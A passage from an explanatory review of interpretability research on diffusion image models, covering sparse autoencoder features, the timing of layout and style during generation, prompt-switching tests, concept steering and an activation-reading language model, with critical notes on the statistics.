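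At the bottleneck, 20 active features explained 63% of the variance in the block's contribution at the first step and 57% at the middle and last steps, so they miss roughly two-fifths of it. Fixing the number of active features also produced some that responded only at corners or edges, whatever the picture showed. The researchers suspect that these only reduce the reconstruction error where the autoencoder lacks enough meaningful features.

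### A rough layout at the first step

To name the features, the researchers generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and had vision programs outline and label the objects. They named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active and the object's outline had an intersection over union above 0.5. A feature that responds to round things could therefore be named "plate".

These names make it possible to predict where an object will appear:

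1. At each grid position, find the most active features and combine the word vectors of their names.
2. Compare the result with the word vector for a noun in the prompt, such as "men".
3. Mark the positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold.

At the first step, the bottleneck's features predicted the masks of objects in the finished pictures with a mean intersection over union of about 0.26. For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", the predicted masks put the objects in roughly the right places, while the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable.

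A score of 0.26 is low, and the researchers do not compare it with the score of an uninformed guess. In Tang and colleagues' test of DAAM, a mask covering the whole picture scored about 0.21 on the same scale. The two scores are not directly comparable because the pictures were different, but the numerical evidence for a layout at the first step is weaker than the sample pictures suggest.

The score improved greatly by the middle of generation and then levelled off, partly because of the reference masks, which Tinaz and colleagues consider less accurate than many of their own late predictions. At the last step, the mask for "church" left out the doors and windows, apparently because features with more specific names covered those areas instead.

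### The same edits early, midway and late

The researchers also used the features to intervene in generation. To confine a dog to the top left of a picture, they added the directions of all features named "dog" at the bottleneck positions in that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature's direction everywhere. They repeated both edits in three stages, at noise levels 1.0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.2, and 0.2 to 0.

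The layout test used ten objects, and a segmentation program checked which quarter of the picture contained the object's centre. The style test used features for cartoons, beaches and paintings on 1,000 prompts. A style edit counted as a success if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's names.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
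|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Guessing would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time, so layout edits worked early and almost never afterwards. However, the researchers used an edit strength of 4,000 early, 400 midway and 1,000 late, so some of the early advantage could come from stronger edits. Strength is unlikely to explain all of it, because the middle edits already distorted the pictures without moving the objects. One middle edit turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book that filled the scene, so an object's identity can apparently still change after its position is fixed.

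The style results are harder to interpret. Any rise in similarity counts as a success, so an edit with a random effect would succeed about half the time. The average rise was small in every stage and largest midway (0.021, compared with 0.007 early and 0.006 late). The researchers chose the three style features for the middle step by inspecting pictures, but picked those for the other two steps automatically by the similarity of their names, so the middle stage may have done best partly because it had the best features.

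An early style edit rearranged the image without giving it the intended style, while a late one changed only fine texture. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the early layout edits had to be so strong partly because the skip connections bypass the bottleneck.

### Switching the prompt partway

A test that works on any text-to-image model requires no access to the activations. Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, begin a picture with one prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen point. If the finished picture shows an old person, the concept could still enter at that point. Repeating the test with different starting noises gives a success rate:

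success(t) = share of pictures that show the concept after a switch at t

A vision-language model judged whether the concept appeared in the image. The researchers replaced any starting noise that produced an old person without the switch. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting in five models, and recorded where the success rate crossed 50% and 70%. On their scale, a larger number means an earlier point in generation.

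Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added earliest. Age and gender could be added as late as about the middle, and accessories such as glasses could be added latest. In SDXL, switching at 0.53 added the accessory 70% of the time, and switching at 0.41 still added it half the time.

The latest point at which an object can be added also depends on the rest of the prompt, so it isn't fixed for a given object. A cat could be added to a living room later than a horse could. A baby could be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, and medical scrubs later to a hospital scene than to a street scene. An unusual combination may require a larger change to a picture that has already taken shape.

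The window closed earlier and more abruptly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX than in Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt. PixArt is a transformer like the first two, so the transformer design does not explain the difference. Unlike the other three, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use rectified flow, a training method in which the noisy image lies on a straight line between the picture and the noise. However, the same position on the scale corresponds to different amounts of noise in the two kinds of model, so the order of concepts within each model is more informative than the exact gap between models.

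The finding that style must enter early is compatible with the successful style edits midway through generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the tests differed in two ways. A prompt switch counted as a success only if the judge recognised the new style in the finished picture, while a feature edit needed only a slight rise in similarity. The feature edits also changed the activations directly, at a strength the researchers chose, whereas a new prompt has only its normal influence. A feature edit can therefore make a picture somewhat more like a cartoon even when it is too late to turn it into one by adding the word "cartoon" to the prompt.

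Görgün and colleagues measure when the prompt can no longer change a feature of the picture, which may differ from when the feature first appears in the activations. Their results are most directly useful for editing. Switching prompts at the 70% point instead of the 30% point raised the match between the change in the picture and the change in the prompt from 0.101 to 0.168, but lowered the similarity to the original picture from 0.934 to 0.835.

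### Broad categories and breeds at low noise

Once the layout is fixed, the remaining steps mainly add detail. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) examined which details are easiest to read at low noise levels. They added noise to real photographs and used an empty prompt, so their results apply to single noise levels; they did not track images through generation. They trained small classifiers to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs from the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT, an early diffusion transformer.

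| Source of the activations | Accuracy at noise level 25 of 1,000 | Accuracy at noise level 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, second decoder block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DiT, block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

The second decoder block, which was also the best for matching object parts, was far better than the bottleneck at distinguishing breeds. Its advantage was much smaller on Caltech-101, a collection of very different things, such as ships and elephants, where overall shape is often enough to tell them apart.

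The researchers also averaged the activations over all positions and trained sparse autoencoders with 32 active features on the result. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers. A low value is meant to show that a feature responds to one class. On Caltech-101, the bottleneck scored 9.4 and the second decoder block 21.3. The bottleneck improved to 8.2 at noise level 200 and worsened to 16.7 at 500. For the breeds, the decoder block scored better than the bottleneck, and its lowest value was at noise level 25.

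The values for breeds are weak evidence because class numbers are arbitrary. A feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 gets a better score than one that mixes breeds 1 and 30. The second decoder block scored 8.6 and the bottleneck scored 9.5, while ten pets picked at random would score about 10. The classifier results are stronger evidence that this block contains information about breeds. The difference on Caltech-101 is too large for the same objection to matter much.

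*Revelio* also compares colour maps of the main components of the activations. Stable Diffusion's maps showed distinct objects, while DiT's were blurred mixtures. The researchers take this as a sign that DiT contains less spatial information. The blurring could also come from massive activations like those in FLUX, which could dominate a component analysis as they dominate cosine similarity.

### Starting from a named concept

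In the studies so far, the features came first and the names later. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, start with a named concept and look for the features that produce it. They use diffusion models of faces, dogs and churches, and train a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations. For faces, the dictionary has 65,536 features. They then train a linear map from the features to an editing shift:

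shift = W z + c

The training loss uses CLIP, as Asyrp's does, and each concept needs 1,000 photographs. The feature with the largest weight in the map for "smiling" becomes the candidate for that concept. To test it, the researchers amplify this feature alone, add the resulting shift to the bottleneck once during sampling, and measure

precision ratio = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

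Classifiers score the attributes. CASL's only convincing lead was for "smiling", where its ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods and 3.20 for Asyrp. It also had the highest ratio for the other four attributes, but by at most 0.13. With only 32 pictures per attribute and standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.2, those four leads could easily be due to chance.

The feature that works best for steering is a poor detector by itself. A classifier given only a concept's top feature was right 66% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 16 features, accuracy was 99% for smiling but only 86% for youth and 82% for a big nose, although He and colleagues describe all five results as above 93%. Information about a concept is evidently spread over many features, even when one of them can produce a visible change. Steering with several features at once made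 the edits less precise, especially at high strength.

The dictionary's size matters too. With 16 features for every channel of the bottleneck, about 6.3% of the features were active on average, and with 512 the share fell to 0.39%. The number of active features still roughly doubled, from about 520 to 1,020, because the larger dictionary has 32 times as many features. A larger dictionary also reconstructs the activations more accurately. It may split one feature into several, so the number of features that correspond to "smiling" depends partly on how the researchers set up the autoencoder.

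### Putting the activations into words

A newer approach does not use the list of features. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model to answer questions about a picture using the diffusion model's activations from before the picture is finished. The language model, called the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), reads activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer.

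A small convolutional network compresses the activations of 1,024 image patches into 64 vectors, which replace 64 word vectors in the language model's input. A question follows them, such as "What color is the capital letter A?" Training used 500,000 generated pictures and about 2.5 million question-answer pairs, which another AI model wrote from the prompts and finished pictures. The researchers trained separate versions for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28.

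At step 6, the noise still has a weight of 0.913 in the mixture. The table shows the share of correct answers at this step for 3,000 questions about things the prompt specified and 3,000 about details it did not specify.

| What the answering model received | Specified in the prompt | Left open by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
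| Predicted clean image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Activations from the right picture | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The rise from 37.5% to 66.6% is the most important result because it shows that the activations contain details of the particular picture, such as the colour of a letter, that DAO could not have guessed from the question. A language model that received the full prompt also did worse than DAO on these questions.

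DAO's lead over the predicted clean image is less informative, because the vision-language model that answered the questions in that test had no special training on blurred, unfinished pictures, while DAO had learned from half a million examples of the same diffusion model's activations. Training the vision-language model on the same number of predicted clean images would show how much of the lead comes from the activations.

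For details that the prompt left open, accuracy rose relatively little between steps 6 and 21 for spatial arrangement, lighting, viewpoint and the presence of objects. It rose most for textures, exact identities, clothing, hair and colours. Most of the gain for colour came before step 13, which fits the finding that a new colour has to be added to the prompt early.

DAO is a much more powerful probe than the linear ones of 2023, so it could more easily pick up patterns that the diffusion model doesn't use. To test for this, Yamamoto and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door, and used DAO to estimate which of 1,375 components of the transformer contributed most to the difference. They then replaced the outputs of the top components in one generation with those from the other. Replacing the top four changed the attribute in 56% of cases,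 compared with 8% for four random components. Replacing 32 raised the figures to 86% and 13%. DAO's answers therefore depend on parts of the network that affect the picture, but some correct answers may still reflect patterns the network doesn't use.

Other AI models wrote the training answers and judged the results, and the researchers did not check the judgements against human ratings. Two different judges agreed on at least 90% of DAO's answers at step 6, so the scores do not depend much on the choice of judge. Wrong answers are harder to interpret than right ones. For example, DAO's accuracy in counting rises sharply only after step 13. The number of objects may remain unsettled until then, or the activations may contain it earlier in a form that DAO cannot decode.
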